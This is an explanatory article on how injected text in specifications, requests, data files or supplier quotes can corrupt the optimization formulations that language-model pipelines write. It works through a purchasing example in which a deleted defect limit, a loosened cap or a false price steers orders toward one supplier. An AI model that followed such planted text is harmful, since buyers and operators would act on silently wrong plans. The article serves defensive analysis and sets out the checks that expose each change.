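# Injected text that corrupts linear and integer programming models written by language models

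## From a written problem to a solver's answer

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when costs and resource use grow in proportion to the quantities chosen. Companies use it and integer programming, its extension to whole-number decisions, to buy materials, roster staff, route trucks and run power stations. Someone first has to write the problem as algebra, which has usually taken a specialist. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2025) cites a survey by Gurobi, a maker of optimisation software, in which 81% of its users held advanced degrees.

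Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the algebra from an ordinary description. Software called a solver then finds an optimal solution to the mathematical problem it receives. The description often has several authors. A purchasing problem, for example, may draw on the buyer's specification, a chain of emails and suppliers' quotes. A supplier who slips a sentence into that material may be able to change the algebra, and the solver will then optimise the changed problem as efficiently as the right one.

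### Linear and integer programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of making a linear objective as small or as large as possible while satisfying linear constraints on some continuous decision variables. "Linear" means that each variable enters only as itself times a fixed number, so that the thousandth unit costs the same as the first. In standard form:

    minimise    c·x
    subject to  Ax ≤ b
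                l ≤ x ≤ u

Here x is the list of variables and c is the list of their coefficients in the objective. Each row of the coefficient table A, with the matching entry of b, defines one constraint, and l and u are the variables' lower and upper bounds. The form also covers "at least" constraints, which become "at most" constraints when multiplied by −1, and equalities, which can be written as pairs of inequalities. The variables, constraints, objective and bounds together make up the formulation.

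Suppose a buyer needs 1,000 units of a part and can order from suppliers A, B and C. Their prices are 10, 11 and 14 per unit, and their defect rates are 4%, 2% and 1%. No supplier may deliver more than 600 units, and the buyer accepts at most 25 defective units in the whole order. With x_A, x_B and x_C for the three order quantities, the formulation is:

    minimise    10 x_A + 11 x_B + 14 x_C
    subject to  x_A + x_B + x_C = 1000
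                0.04 x_A + 0.02 x_B + 0.01 x_C ≤ 25
                0 ≤ x_A, x_B, x_C ≤ 600

The cheapest plan that meets every condition costs 11,000:

| Supplier | Price | Defect rate | Order | Cost | Expected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4% | 300 | 3,000 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 2% | 600 | 6,600 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 1% | 100 | 1,400 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1,000 | 11,000 | 25 |

A short calculation confirms that no cheaper plan exists. Since C supplies whatever A and B do not, x_C = 1,000 − x_A − x_B. Substituting this makes the cost 14,000 − 4x_A − 3x_B and the defect limit 3x_A + x_B ≤ 1,500. Minimising the cost therefore means maximising the saving, 4x_A + 3x_B, which can be rewritten as 4/3 (3x_A + x_B) + 5/3 x_B. The first term is at most 2,000 because of the defect limit, and the second is at most 1,000 because B may deliver no more than 600. The saving is therefore at most 3,000,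 and it equals 3,000 only when both limits are met exactly, at x_B = 600 and x_A = 300.

A constraint is binding if it holds with equality at the optimum. The defect limit (25 of 25) and B's cap (600 of 600) are both binding. The caps on A and C are not reached, and a formulation without them would give the same answer.

The purchasing problem happens to have a whole-number solution. When fractions make no sense and the LP's solution contains them, the modeller needs a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Very often those values are 0 and 1, for no and yes. In an electricity example from Xiao and colleagues, a variable u equals 1 when a generating unit is on and 0 when it is off. The constraint P_min·u ≤ x ≤ P_max·u keeps the unit's output x between a minimum and a maximum while it is on and at zero while it is off.

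A solver reports a status along with its numbers. "Optimal" means that the returned values satisfy every constraint and that no others do better, up to a small numerical tolerance. "Infeasible" means that no values satisfy all the constraints, as when a buyer needs 1,000 units and the suppliers can deliver only 900 in total. "Unbounded" means that the objective can improve without end, usually because the modeller forgot a limit, such as the capacity of a factory whose profit the model maximises. These statuses describe only the formulation. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), states that the guarantee of optimality holds only if the formulation is correct.

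### The modelling pipeline

A modelling pipeline uses a language model to turn a written problem into a formulation or into solver code, which a computer then runs. For the purchasing problem, it would work roughly as follows. The language model receives the buyer's request and the suppliers' quotes. It names the variables, here the three order quantities, and extracts 1,000, 25 and 600 from the buyer's text and the prices and defect rates from the quotes. It writes the objective and the constraints, then generates a program, often in Python, that passes them to a solver. After the program runs, the language model reports the status, the cost and the orders to the buyer in plain words.

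Some systems write out the formulation before any code, and others go straight to the program. Systems also differ in where the numbers come from. Xiao and colleagues distinguish concrete modelling, in which the description contains the numbers, from abstract modelling, in which the description gives only the structure and the numbers are supplied separately. They consider abstract modelling more common in industry, because a firm can reuse the model with new data, although most research has studied concrete modelling. The difference matters for security because in concrete modelling, altering a single sentence can directly change a coefficient.

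Xiao and colleagues point out that problem descriptions carry implicit constraints that an expert would infer, so a reviewer cannot always find a missing constraint by checking the model against each sentence of the description.

Many pipelines add a loop in which the language model sees the result of running its code and revises the code. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot generation with repeated running and repair on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks (sets of test problems with known answers). For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the loop raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 65.2%. However, the loop relies mostly on visible failures. Peran and colleagues report that error messages help with only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. The rest are "silent" failures, in which the code runs cleanly but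 solves the wrong problem. A constraint lost because of planted text would be another silent failure, with no error message to prompt a repair.

### From NL4Opt to agents

Much of this research grew out of NL4Opt (Natural Language for Optimization), a competition that Ramamonjison and colleagues described in 2023. Its test set held 289 fairly simple problems. According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the organisers split the task into labelling the relevant entities in the text and then writing a formulation from the labelled text. Early entrants used small language models such as BERT and BART. Another group soon dropped the split and prompted GPT-3.5 for the whole formulation in one step, which worked on simple instances but failed on harder ones. Later designs assigned formulation, coding and checking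 to separate agents, which are language models that can call tools and act on the results. Other groups trained open models on synthetic problems, and this work continues.

The task is close to solved on the original competition problems, NL4Opt, for which Peran and colleagues list a best result of 97.3%. The best results in their table are lower for two other benchmarks: 57% for IndustryOR, a set of 100 real industrial cases, and 31.1% for RetailOpt-190, whose problems combine several constraints that bind together. Luo and colleagues obtained a best average of 73.3% across their nine benchmarks.

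These figures are biased in both directions. Luo and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial systems, which are far larger, would presumably do better. But Peran and colleagues call the published scores optimistic because the benchmarks' reference answers contain many errors. Graders also often check only the final objective value, which can be right even when constraints are missing, as it would be in the purchasing problem without its caps on A and C. Wrong formulations still seem common on realistic problems, even without an attacker. In the RetailOpt-190 tests that Peran and colleagues cite, an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced code that yielded a feasible solution 91.1% of the time and a correct formulation 0.5% of the time. Someone who finds a missing constraint in a formulation written by a language model therefore has no immediate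 reason to suspect sabotage.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many security weaknesses to this lack of separate channels. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data. In the equivalent attack on language models, called prompt injection, someone without authority over the task puts instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them.

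In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's own user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker alters an outside resource, such as a document or web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an external source that the agent consults but that has no legitimate authority to direct it. When a modelling pipeline reads a supplier's quote for a buyer, the buyer is the user, the pipeline is the agent, and the quote is the external source.

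In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) put retrieved reference content and training data in a separate supply-chain category. They label it "partially trusted", though they note that most researchers trust it. The category covers retrieval-augmented modelling, in which the pipeline fetches stored example formulations and shows them to the language model.

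Instruction injection is planted text that gives the language model a command, such as to disregard part of the buyer's request. Data injection is planted text that states a false fact, number or business rule without giving a command, such as a sentence in supplier A's quote that misreports the buyer's own quality policy. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on what agents store between tasks, describes nearly the same thing as "policy conformant fact injection", in which invented policies or procedures are written to look like ordinary knowledge and contain no explicit instruction.

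In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition, in which instruction injection makes the model treat planted text as part of its instructions, while data injection makes it treat the text as data from a trusted source, such as the sender field that an email service fills in. Under data injection, the agent still carries out the user's task, but with the attacker's values. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and their data injection in up to 50%. They tested general-purpose agents rather than modelling pipelines, but a pipeline that writes an LP from a false number is also still doing what the buyer asked.

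An experiment on industrial documents supports the same conclusion, with some caveats. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five language models turn documents such as safety sheets and supplier quotes into structured records, and ran 3,000 trials with planted text. On every task, falsified information succeeded more often than any other kind of attack, with rates ranging from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance planning. Attempts to override the instructions succeeded in 47.7% of trials overall. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet that the paper names inconsistently, followed no overrides but accepted falsified information 45% of the time.

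The other four models were GPT-4o and three small open ones, all well behind the current state of the art, so the absolute rates may be out of date. The falsification texts may also have included instructions to the model to change a value. The procurement task resembles the number-extraction step of a pipeline, but the study did not run a solver.

There is also no sharp line between data injection and ordinary lying. A supplier who understates its own defect rate deceives the buyer whether a person or a language model reads the quote, and the buyer did ask the supplier for that number. The weakness specific to these pipelines is that a quote can change values the supplier has no authority to set, such as the buyer's defect limit or a competitor's price.

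### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker can write, wants and knows. The literature makes modest assumptions about what the attacker can write. Choi and colleagues assume the attacker can write to outside resources that the agent will later retrieve, but has no access to the agent, the developer's prompt or the user's request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists a web page, an email, a document, an API response (data that another program returns) or a database record as sufficient. NIST calls this capability resource control. A supplier has it once invited to quote. An attacker who can edit the specification itself, say through a shared folder or a stolen account, is in a much stronger position because the false text then carries the buyer's authority.

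The attacker here aims for what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the system's output serves the attacker instead of the system's intended objective. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 study attacks with this aim. A supplier would want a plan that looks normal but gives it a larger order or a better price. Three changes to the formulation could produce such a plan. Constraint deletion leaves out a required constraint, bound loosening weakens a constraint's numerical limit, and objective reweighting changes a cost, profit or penalty coefficient.

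*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats an attacker's access to the language model and knowledge of the particular task as independent. Access ranges from full access to the model's internal parameters ("white-box") to only sending it text and seeing the replies ("black-box"). A supplier may have even less than black-box access, because it seldom sees what the buyer's system produces. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies language models that read security logs, assumes that the attacker knows a language model will process the text at some point but has not seen the prompt, and calls this the realistic case.

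A supplier may know a good deal about the task, since a request for quotes often states the quantity and the quality limit. Rivals' prices stay secret, and without them supplier A cannot compute which constraints bind. But if it knows that its price is low and its defect rate is high, it can guess that the defect limit keeps its order small.

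## How outside text reaches the model in published systems

Researchers who build modelling pipelines usually write about accuracy and seldom about attackers, but their papers describe which text the language model reads and what it writes afterwards. If it reads a supplier's quote and then writes the constraints, a path exists from the quote to the constraints. A design paper can show that such a path exists, but only experiments can measure how often false sentences in outside text would change what the language model writes.

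Four published designs take in text in different forms. OptiMUS reads a complete problem description. EvoOpt-LLM reads requests to extend an existing model. A supply-chain planning assistant reads chat requests and changes stored settings. Agents in the ORAgentBench benchmark read folders of operational files.

### Problem descriptions

*OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) splits a written problem description into parts before writing any algebra. One prompt extracts the parameters, which are fixed quantities such as prices and capacities. Another divides the text into an objective and a list of constraints. A third prompt then removes constraints that the language model classifies as redundant, unnecessary or incorrect. Separate agents write a formula and solver code for each remaining item, and an evaluator agent runs the code and reports any errors.

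In the purchasing problem, suppose the buyer pastes supplier A's quote into the description, and the quote contains a false sentence about the buyer's quality policy. If the sentence gives the defect limit as 40 instead of 25, the pipeline may store 40. OptiMUS replaces numbers with symbols and stores the values separately from the formulas, so the constraint would still limit total defects to a symbol such as MaxDefects, and a reviewer who checked only the formulas would miss the error. If the sentence states that the limit no longer applies, the language model may leave the constraint off the list or remove it during the clean-up. A false price for supplier B would become a coefficient in the objective.

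The clean-up prompt has a legitimate purpose, since language models invent constraints. In *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, a talk on the same project, Udell (2026) showed OptiMUS requiring whole-number production volumes in a problem that gave no reason for them. But the prompt also makes deleting constraints a routine step, and the language model chooses which to delete based on its own reading of the text.

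OptiMUS also writes a short background summary of the problem and includes it in every later prompt to improve common-sense reasoning. A false claim in the summary would be in the prompt each time the language model worked on a constraint.

A later version has more checks. AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *OptiMUS-0.3*, added follow-up questions that prompt the language model to reconsider its output, such as whether both sides of a constraint have the same units. Udell gives counts for how well this works on honest mistakes:

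| Step | Wrong items changed | Correct items changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting constraints | 41 of 50 | 7 of 226 |
| Writing the formulas | 22 of 26 | 2 of 233 |

Without the extraction checks, accuracy on the team's own benchmark, NLP4LP, fell from 73.7% to 60.5%. These are good results for a method that takes fairly little computation. However, the checks mostly test whether the formulation makes sense and matches the description, so a formulation that faithfully copies a false description should pass. The published examples of the check questions also concern items that OptiMUS has already extracted, so they would not help with a constraint it failed to extract.

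OptiMUS-0.3 can also rate its confidence in each output from 1 to 5 and request help from the user or a stronger language model when the rating is below 5. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues turned this feature off by default in their experiments so that the tests could run without a person. Users of their web application can inspect and edit every output, which is probably the best chance of catching a false rule. The confidence rating seems less likely to catch one, because a clearly worded false rule may well get a 5.

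The last check is a run-and-repair loop in which the language model may change any part of the program, for up to five attempts. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues warn that a pipeline can clear an error by deleting the code that caused it, which is one reason they score systems on correct answers and not on error rates. An attacker who controls an entry in a data file could, in principle, make the code for one constraint crash so that the repair step deletes it.

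*EvoOpt-LLM* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a module that writes whole models from descriptions. Its automatic repairs deal with variable names, syntax, solver compatibility and missing structural pieces such as index ranges. These repairs can make a program run, but they cannot detect a false business rule. After the module was trained on 3,000 examples, 65.9% of the models it generated ran and 26.4% gave the correct solution.

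### Requests to change an existing model

Companies rarely write a new model each time a rule changes. He and colleagues therefore trained another module to edit a model that already works. Its input is an LP file, a plain-text file that lists the objective, constraints and variables in a form that solvers can read, together with a written description of a new business rule. Its output is an extended LP file. The training examples cover five kinds of rule, including machine set-up times, batch sizes and staffing limits. A staffing limit takes this form:

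    Σ_m r_m y_(m,t) ≤ R_t    for every period t

Here y_(m,t) equals 1 if machine m runs in period t and 0 otherwise, r_m is the number of workers the machine needs, and R_t is the number available. A short request can therefore lead to new variables, constraints and numbers.

The module is supposed to keep the original objective and constraints. If it does, the buyer is considerably protected, because every required constraint remains and additions can only rule out plans, so a minimised cost cannot fall. But an added constraint can still favour an outsider. In the purchasing problem, suppose a false rule limits supplier B to 300 units. The cheapest plan then buys 400 units from A, up from 300, and 300 each from B and C. The buyer's cost rises from 11,000 to 11,500, although every original constraint still holds.

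It is also unclear how reliably the module keeps the original content. He and colleagues trained it on examples in which the old content survives. As evidence that the module preserves it, they give two worked cases but no measured success rate. The module is trained to output the whole modified file, so the language model could alter the objective by mistake or because of planted text. Comparing the old and new files line by line would reveal such a change.

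Two of the five kinds of rule are also hard to reconcile with the promise to preserve everything. One allows production to stop and resume, and the other allows an order to arrive in several deliveries. He and colleagues describe both as relaxing assumptions of the original model. If a constraint in the original file requires a single delivery, nothing added to the file can permit split deliveries while that constraint remains. Comparing the files would then flag legitimate edits too, and someone would have to decide which ones to accept.

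The planning assistant in *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) limits the language model's role differently. It serves a retailer that moves stock between distribution centres, and an expert wrote its mixed-integer model in advance. A planner types a request on a web page, and a parser agent extracts the products, dates and type of decision. If the request is to change a setting, a configuration agent edits files that hold inventory policies, supply constraints, links between centres, service levels and demand forecasts. Another agent builds the model from these settings and passes it to the SCIP solver. OptiGuide, an earlier supply-chain assistant, instead uses a language model to write code to answer a planner's question.

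Changing settings is enough to change the plan, even if the formulas stay the same. The model calculates stock at each centre as last period's stock plus transfers in, minus demand. If someone inflates the demand forecast for one centre, the model will calculate a shortage there and may send it stock that other centres need.

Venkatachalam writes that the configuration agent validates changes but does not explain which changes it would reject. The system records whether the user is an analyst, a manager or an executive and adjusts the level of detail in its answers to suit that role, but the paper describes no limits on which settings each role may change. A second language model checks the prepared context for completeness and quality, not whether the sender had the right to make the request. The web page sends requests to the server through an API, which lets programs exchange requests,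 so another program, such as an email assistant, could perhaps submit them too.

A language model also writes the explanation of the plan. In the case study, its report listed high demand and forecasts at one centre as the reasons for transfers there, and gave the savings from avoided shortages as $394,734. If a forecast were false, the report could be just as coherent, because the language model would base its explanation on the same false number.

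### Data and configuration files

A data file is a smaller risk if the language model never reads it. In OptiMUS, the language model sees each parameter's symbol, dimensions and definition, while the program loads the values separately. The developers did this mainly to keep prompts short, but it also prevents a supplier who edits the data file from getting the language model to drop a constraint, except perhaps through the crash and repair described above. The supplier can still falsify a price.

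General-purpose agents usually read the files themselves. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives these agents 107 tasks from areas such as manufacturing, transport and healthcare. Each task has a written brief, several data files and a configuration, and some also simulate a user who sends further messages. The agent explores the files, decides how to model the problem, then writes and runs a program. Because the agent writes the whole formulation, text in any file could affect any part of it.

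Li and colleagues deliberately supply files that preserve the "operational semantics" of the problem instead of a ready-made model, so the agent has to work out the formulation itself. This makes the benchmark more realistic, but it also rules out the simple defence of treating the files purely as numbers, because an agent that ignored what they implied about the rules would fail many of the tasks.

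The benchmark tests each submitted plan with a hidden program, written separately for each task, and gives no credit to a plan that breaks a hard constraint. This test would catch a deleted constraint whenever the plan violated that constraint. However, the program is part of the benchmark, not the agents, so a company would need to write its own and establish the correct constraints without relying on the files that the agent had read.

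The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. Li and colleagues attribute 54.8% of failed attempts to modelling problems, such as missing operational rules or formulations too large to solve. Newer models would probably do better. No attacker was involved, and the developers wrote or checked all the files, so the results don't directly measure how agents respond to planted text.

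One experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that supporting text can noticeably affect results. They ran the GPT-5.4 agent with and without general written guidance on operations research. With the guidance, the agent passed 15 of the 32 easy tasks instead of 20, and 7 of the 34 hard tasks instead of 6. They ran each condition only once, so part of the difference may be chance. Unlike injected text, the guidance was also meant to help and came from the people running the test.

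### Which text can change which part

The table shows which parts of the formulation each kind of text can reach. An entry means only that a path exists in the named design. "Unintended" marks a change that the developers trained the system to avoid.

| Source of text | Variables | Objective | Constraints | Bounds | Numerical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | OptiMUS, EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench | OptiMUS, EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench | OptiMUS, EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench | OptiMUS, EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench | OptiMUS, EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench |
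| Email or chat request | EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench | ORAgentBench; EvoOpt-LLM (unintended) | EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench, planning assistant | EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench, planning assistant | EvoOpt-LLM, ORAgentBench, planning assistant |
| Data file with column names and notes | ORAgentBench | ORAgentBench | ORAgentBench | ORAgentBench | OptiMUS, ORAgentBench |
| Counterparty document | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
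| Retrieved example | None | None | None | None | None |

In OptiMUS, the numerical data include the objective's coefficients, so a false price in a data file changes the weights in the objective even though the formula stays the same. The planning assistant's settings may also include the penalties and costs in its objective, but Venkatachalam does not list them among the settings that a request can change. The data-file row for ORAgentBench is based on the agents' access to whole files, not on any test of misleading column names or notes.

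None of the four designs has a separate input for documents from suppliers or customers. Text from these documents enters the system when someone copies it into a specification, request or data file, and it can then affect anything that input can affect.

The row for retrieved examples is empty because these designs do not retrieve any. OptiMUS gives the language model a fixed set chosen by its developers, and the planning assistant keeps its examples in a template. If a pipeline retrieved examples from a store that outsiders could edit, outside text could also reach the model through those examples.

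### Authority and wording

Suppose a staffing model limits each employee to 10 hours of overtime a month:

    o_(e,t) ≤ 10    for every employee e and month t

Suppose a planner writes, "The overtime limit no longer applies in March." The pipeline should drop the overtime constraints for that month, or it will produce the wrong roster. But if an outside staffing agency puts the same sentence in its monthly availability report without the planner's approval, dropping the constraints does what an attacker would want. No analysis of the wording alone can distinguish the two cases.

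Filtering out commands is therefore not enough. When the sentence comes from the agency, it is a data injection, so a filter that looked for commands would let it through. A stricter filter could block every statement that changes a rule, but it would also block the planner's changes. EvoOpt-LLM's editing module would then have no input, since it works from statements of this kind. Udell lists changing requirements and many stakeholders among the things that make real problems difficult, and she argues that models need to be easy to edit.

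Checking whether a statement is true would not fully solve the problem either. The agency may be right that the company is considering a waiver, but it has no authority to put the waiver into effect. A source's authority also depends on which number is at issue. A shift supervisor, for example, may have authority to report absences but not to waive overtime limits.

Knowing who sent the message helps but may not be enough. If the planner forwards the agency's report with a note asking for a new roster, the sentence about the waiver comes from someone with authority over overtime. She may have agreed to the waiver, or she may not have read that far. A human colleague might also be unsure and would probably ask her.

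Published systems generally do not record where each part of a problem came from. OptiMUS, for example, stores a description, a formula and code for each constraint, but not its source. Its manager agent is told that the user has "already given us the problem description", which treats the whole text as the user's own. Some defence designs therefore record the source of each constraint and number before the language model combines them.

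## What tampering does to a linear program

A solver's "optimal" status means that the plan is optimal for the formulation the solver received. The proof that no plan in the purchasing problem costs less than 11,000 used the multipliers 4/3 and 5/3. Solvers for linear programs compute such multipliers along with the plan, so anyone can check the result by hand.

Suppose the pipeline leaves out the defect limit. The saving compared with paying C's price for every unit is 4x_A + 3x_B, which equals 3(x_A + x_B) + x_A. The first term is at most 3,000 because the buyer needs only 1,000 units, and the second is at most 600 because of A's cap. The saving therefore cannot exceed 3,600, and buying 600 units from A and 400 from B achieves it. This proof is as sound as the first, but it applies to a problem without the buyer's defect limit. The solver cannot detect the omission because it has no other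 copy of the buyer's requirements to compare with the formulation.

*Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data* (2017) models an attacker who feeds false data to a power grid operator. The operator's software then produces a schedule that keeps every line within its limit in the model but overloads a real line.

### Deleting or loosening a constraint

Deleting a constraint or loosening a bound enlarges the feasible set, which is the set of plans that satisfy every constraint. Any plan that satisfied the old constraints also satisfies the new ones, so when the solver minimises cost, the reported cost either falls or stays the same.

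No plan that obeys all the original constraints costs less than 11,000, so a plan with a lower reported cost always breaks at least one of them. A buyer with an independent list of the constraints can catch any such violation by testing the final plan against it.

Without the defect limit, the cheapest plan is to buy 600 units from A, 400 from B and none from C. It costs 10,400 and results in 32 expected defects (24 from A and 8 from B), above the permitted 25. The order from A doubles, and the buyer sees the cost fall by 600.

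Loosening a constraint has a smaller effect in this example. If the pipeline raises B's cap from 600 to 660, the cheapest plan is 280 units from A, 660 from B and 60 from C, at a cost of 10,900. Each extra unit from B costs 11. To stay within the defect limit, the buyer takes a third of a unit less from A and two-thirds of a unit less from C, which saves 10/3 + 28/3. The net saving is 5/3 per unit, or 100 for 60 units.

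This 5/3 is the shadow price of B's cap, the amount by which the optimal cost changes per unit change in the cap. It holds only over a certain range. C's order shrinks as the cap rises and reaches zero at a cap of 750. Above 750, the cap no longer binds, so raising it further has no effect.

The defect limit has a shadow price of about 133 per permitted defect, because allowing one more defect lets the buyer replace 33.3 units from C with units from A, saving 4 on each. This price holds until the limit reaches 28, when the order from C falls to zero. After that, units from A can only replace units from B, which saves 50 per additional defect. At a limit of 32, the order from A reaches its cap.

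| Defect limit in the model | Order from A | Order from B | Order from C | Reported cost | Expected defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (correct) | 300 | 600 | 100 | 11,000 | 25 |
| 28 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 10,600 | 28 |
| 32 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 10,400 | 32 |
| 40 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 10,400 | 32 |
| None | 600 | 400 | 0 | 10,400 | 32 |

A false limit of 40 thus has the same effect as deleting the constraint, although a reviewer would still find a defect limit in the formulation. The table also shows why shadow prices are a poor guide to large changes. Multiplying the shadow price of 133 by the seven extra defects predicts a saving of 933, but the actual saving is 600.

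A false coefficient in a constraint can have the same effect as a loosened limit. If the pipeline records A's defect rate as 3% instead of 4%, the solver orders 500 units each from A and B at a cost of 10,500. The model shows 25 defects, but the true number is 30. Even a small error breaks a binding constraint, because the plan has no slack to absorb it. If the pipeline records A's rate as 3.96%, which is only 1% too low, the plan actually contains about 25.1 defects.

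In *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, Bienstock and Sisson (2026) measure this exposure as the largest amount by which a plan could violate its constraints if an adversary altered the coefficients within an allowed set. Their method looks for a plan with much lower exposure and a slightly worse objective value, or proves that none exists.

Tightening a limit has the opposite effect on cost. The false rule that held supplier B to 300 units raised the buyer's cost, yet the resulting plan would pass a check against the original list. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes the same attack on a power grid. Understating the capacity of a transmission corridor makes it appear congested when it is not, so the operator's software schedules more expensive generators.

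### Changing a price

Objective reweighting doesn't change the feasible set, so the solver still picks a plan that obeys every constraint, but it ranks the plans by the wrong costs. If an LP has a single optimal plan, that plan lies at a vertex, a corner of the feasible set where enough constraints bind to fix every variable. Changing a cost either leaves the same vertex cheapest or moves the plan to another vertex.

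Suppose the pipeline records C's price as 11 instead of 14. C then appears to cost the same as B and has fewer defects, so buying from C leaves room for more of the cheap units from A. The solver orders 500 units from A, none from B and 500 from C, with exactly 25 expected defects. It reports a cost of 10,500, but at C's true price the plan costs 12,000, which is 1,000 more than the plan based on the correct price.

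The buyer loses money only if it pays 14, for example because the false price is in a planning document and the true one is in the contract. If C had made a binding offer at 11, the solver would have found a good deal.

Smaller changes to C's price leave the orders unchanged. If the recorded price is p, the correct plan, with 100 units from C, appears to cost 9,600 + 100p, and the plan with 500 units from C appears to cost 5,000 + 500p. The two costs are equal at p = 11.50. With a recorded price of 12, the solver reports a cost of 10,800 instead of 11,000 and returns the same orders. At 11.49, the order from C rises from 100 units to 500. This coefficient's sensitivity range, over which the plan stays optimal if nothing else changes, is 11.50 and above.

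The orders depend on how the prices compare with each other. The buyer always purchases 1,000 units, so adding 1 to all three prices adds 1,000 to the cost of every plan and leaves the orders unchanged.

An outsider can also misstate a rival's price. If the pipeline records B's price as 13, or anything above about 12.67, the solver again returns a plan to order 500 units from A and 500 from C. The reported and true costs of this plan are both 12,000, because it includes no units from B. The invoices will match the plan, so the buyer would have to check B's price to find the error, even though it buys nothing from B.

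The sudden jump is typical of linear objectives. *Targeted Algorithmic Purpose-Driven Cyber Attacks in Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (Fakouri Fard and Liu, 2025) studies electric cars that jointly compute a charging schedule, where one car secretly adds its own goal to the shared objective. The paper proves a limit on how far the schedule can move, but the limit depends on the objective curving upwards and grows without bound as the curvature approaches zero. A linear objective has no curvature, so this result does not protect the buyer.

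### Are constraints easier to exploit than prices?

Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of false prices and false limits in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*. They proved that if the binding constraints completely determine the plan, as they do at an ordinary corner of an LP, small enough changes to the objective's coefficients leave the plan unchanged. But even a small change to a binding constraint's limit moves the plan.

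They tested the idea on a ventilation fan whose operator minimises power use within a permitted operating region. The attacker had the same numerical budget for changing either the objective or the region:

| Attack | Actual power use | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.97 | |
| False objective coefficients | 14.26 | Expects only 12.42 |
| Tightened region | 17.76 | Uses 27% more power |
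| Loosened region | 10.79 in the model | Plan breaks the true limit |

Bakker and colleagues conclude that constraints are probably much more attractive targets. The fan problem is not an LP, though, because its permitted region is a disc with no corners. In the purchasing problem, the false price for C costs the buyer more than the false cap for B does, because the price change is large enough to move the plan to a different corner.

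Another of their examples suggests that a number is more useful to an attacker when it appears in several places in a model. In a heating and cooling problem, they falsified the outdoor temperature, which appears in both the objective and the constraints. Power use rose by 10–12%, compared with 2–4% when they falsified two parameters that describe how the room warms and cools. The total quantity in a purchasing model could be a similar target if it also determined storage and transport needs.

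### How visible each change is

| | Defect limit deleted | B's cap raised to 660 | C's price recorded as 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from A, B, C | 600, 400, 0 | 280, 660, 60 | 500, 0, 500 |
| Who gains most | A, by 300 units | B, by 60 units | C, by 400 units |
| Increase in that supplier's revenue | 3,000 | 660 | 5,600 |
| Change in reported cost | −600 | −100 | −500 |
| Cost at true prices | 10,400 | 10,900 | 12,000 |
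| Original limit broken | Defects: 32 instead of 25 | B's order: 660 instead of 600 | None |
| Number of constraints | One fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Simple check that exposes it | Compare the list of constraints with the buyer's own | Compare the cap with the approved value | Compare the price with the contract |

All three changes lower the reported cost, so a buyer who looks only at the total will see each as an improvement. Deletion is the easiest to find by inspection, but only if the reviewer knows what should be there. When a language model writes a formulation from scratch, the reviewer may have no earlier version to compare it with.

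Checking the finished plan against the original limits reveals the deletion and the loosening, but not the false price. Recalculating the cost from the contracts reveals a false price unless it belongs to a supplier that receives no order, such as B at 13. Comparing every number in the formulation with its approved source would catch all of these cases, as long as the planted text never reached that source.

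Guessing at a correction instead can be harmful. Bakker and colleagues also simulated an operator who loosened the fan's limits in the mistaken belief that someone had tightened them. The resulting plan broke the true limit by 4.92 on their scale, more than twice the 2.20 from a deliberate attack.

### Constraints that do not bind yet

Leaving out A's cap does not change the honest plan, in which A supplies only 300 of its permitted 600 units. To see why, suppose that removing the cap made some cheaper plan possible. Replacing a small part of the current plan with the same share of the cheaper one would also lower the cost, and A's order would still be below 600. But the current plan was already the cheapest with the cap in place, so no such plan exists. (The argument can fail when variables must be whole numbers.)

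The omission starts to matter when the data change. Suppose A later cuts its defect rate from 4% to 2%. With all the caps, the cheapest plan is 600 units from A and 400 from B, at a cost of 10,400. Without A's cap, the buyer orders all 1,000 units from A for 10,000. The 20 expected defects are well within the limit, but the buyer now depends on a single supplier, which the cap may have been meant to prevent.

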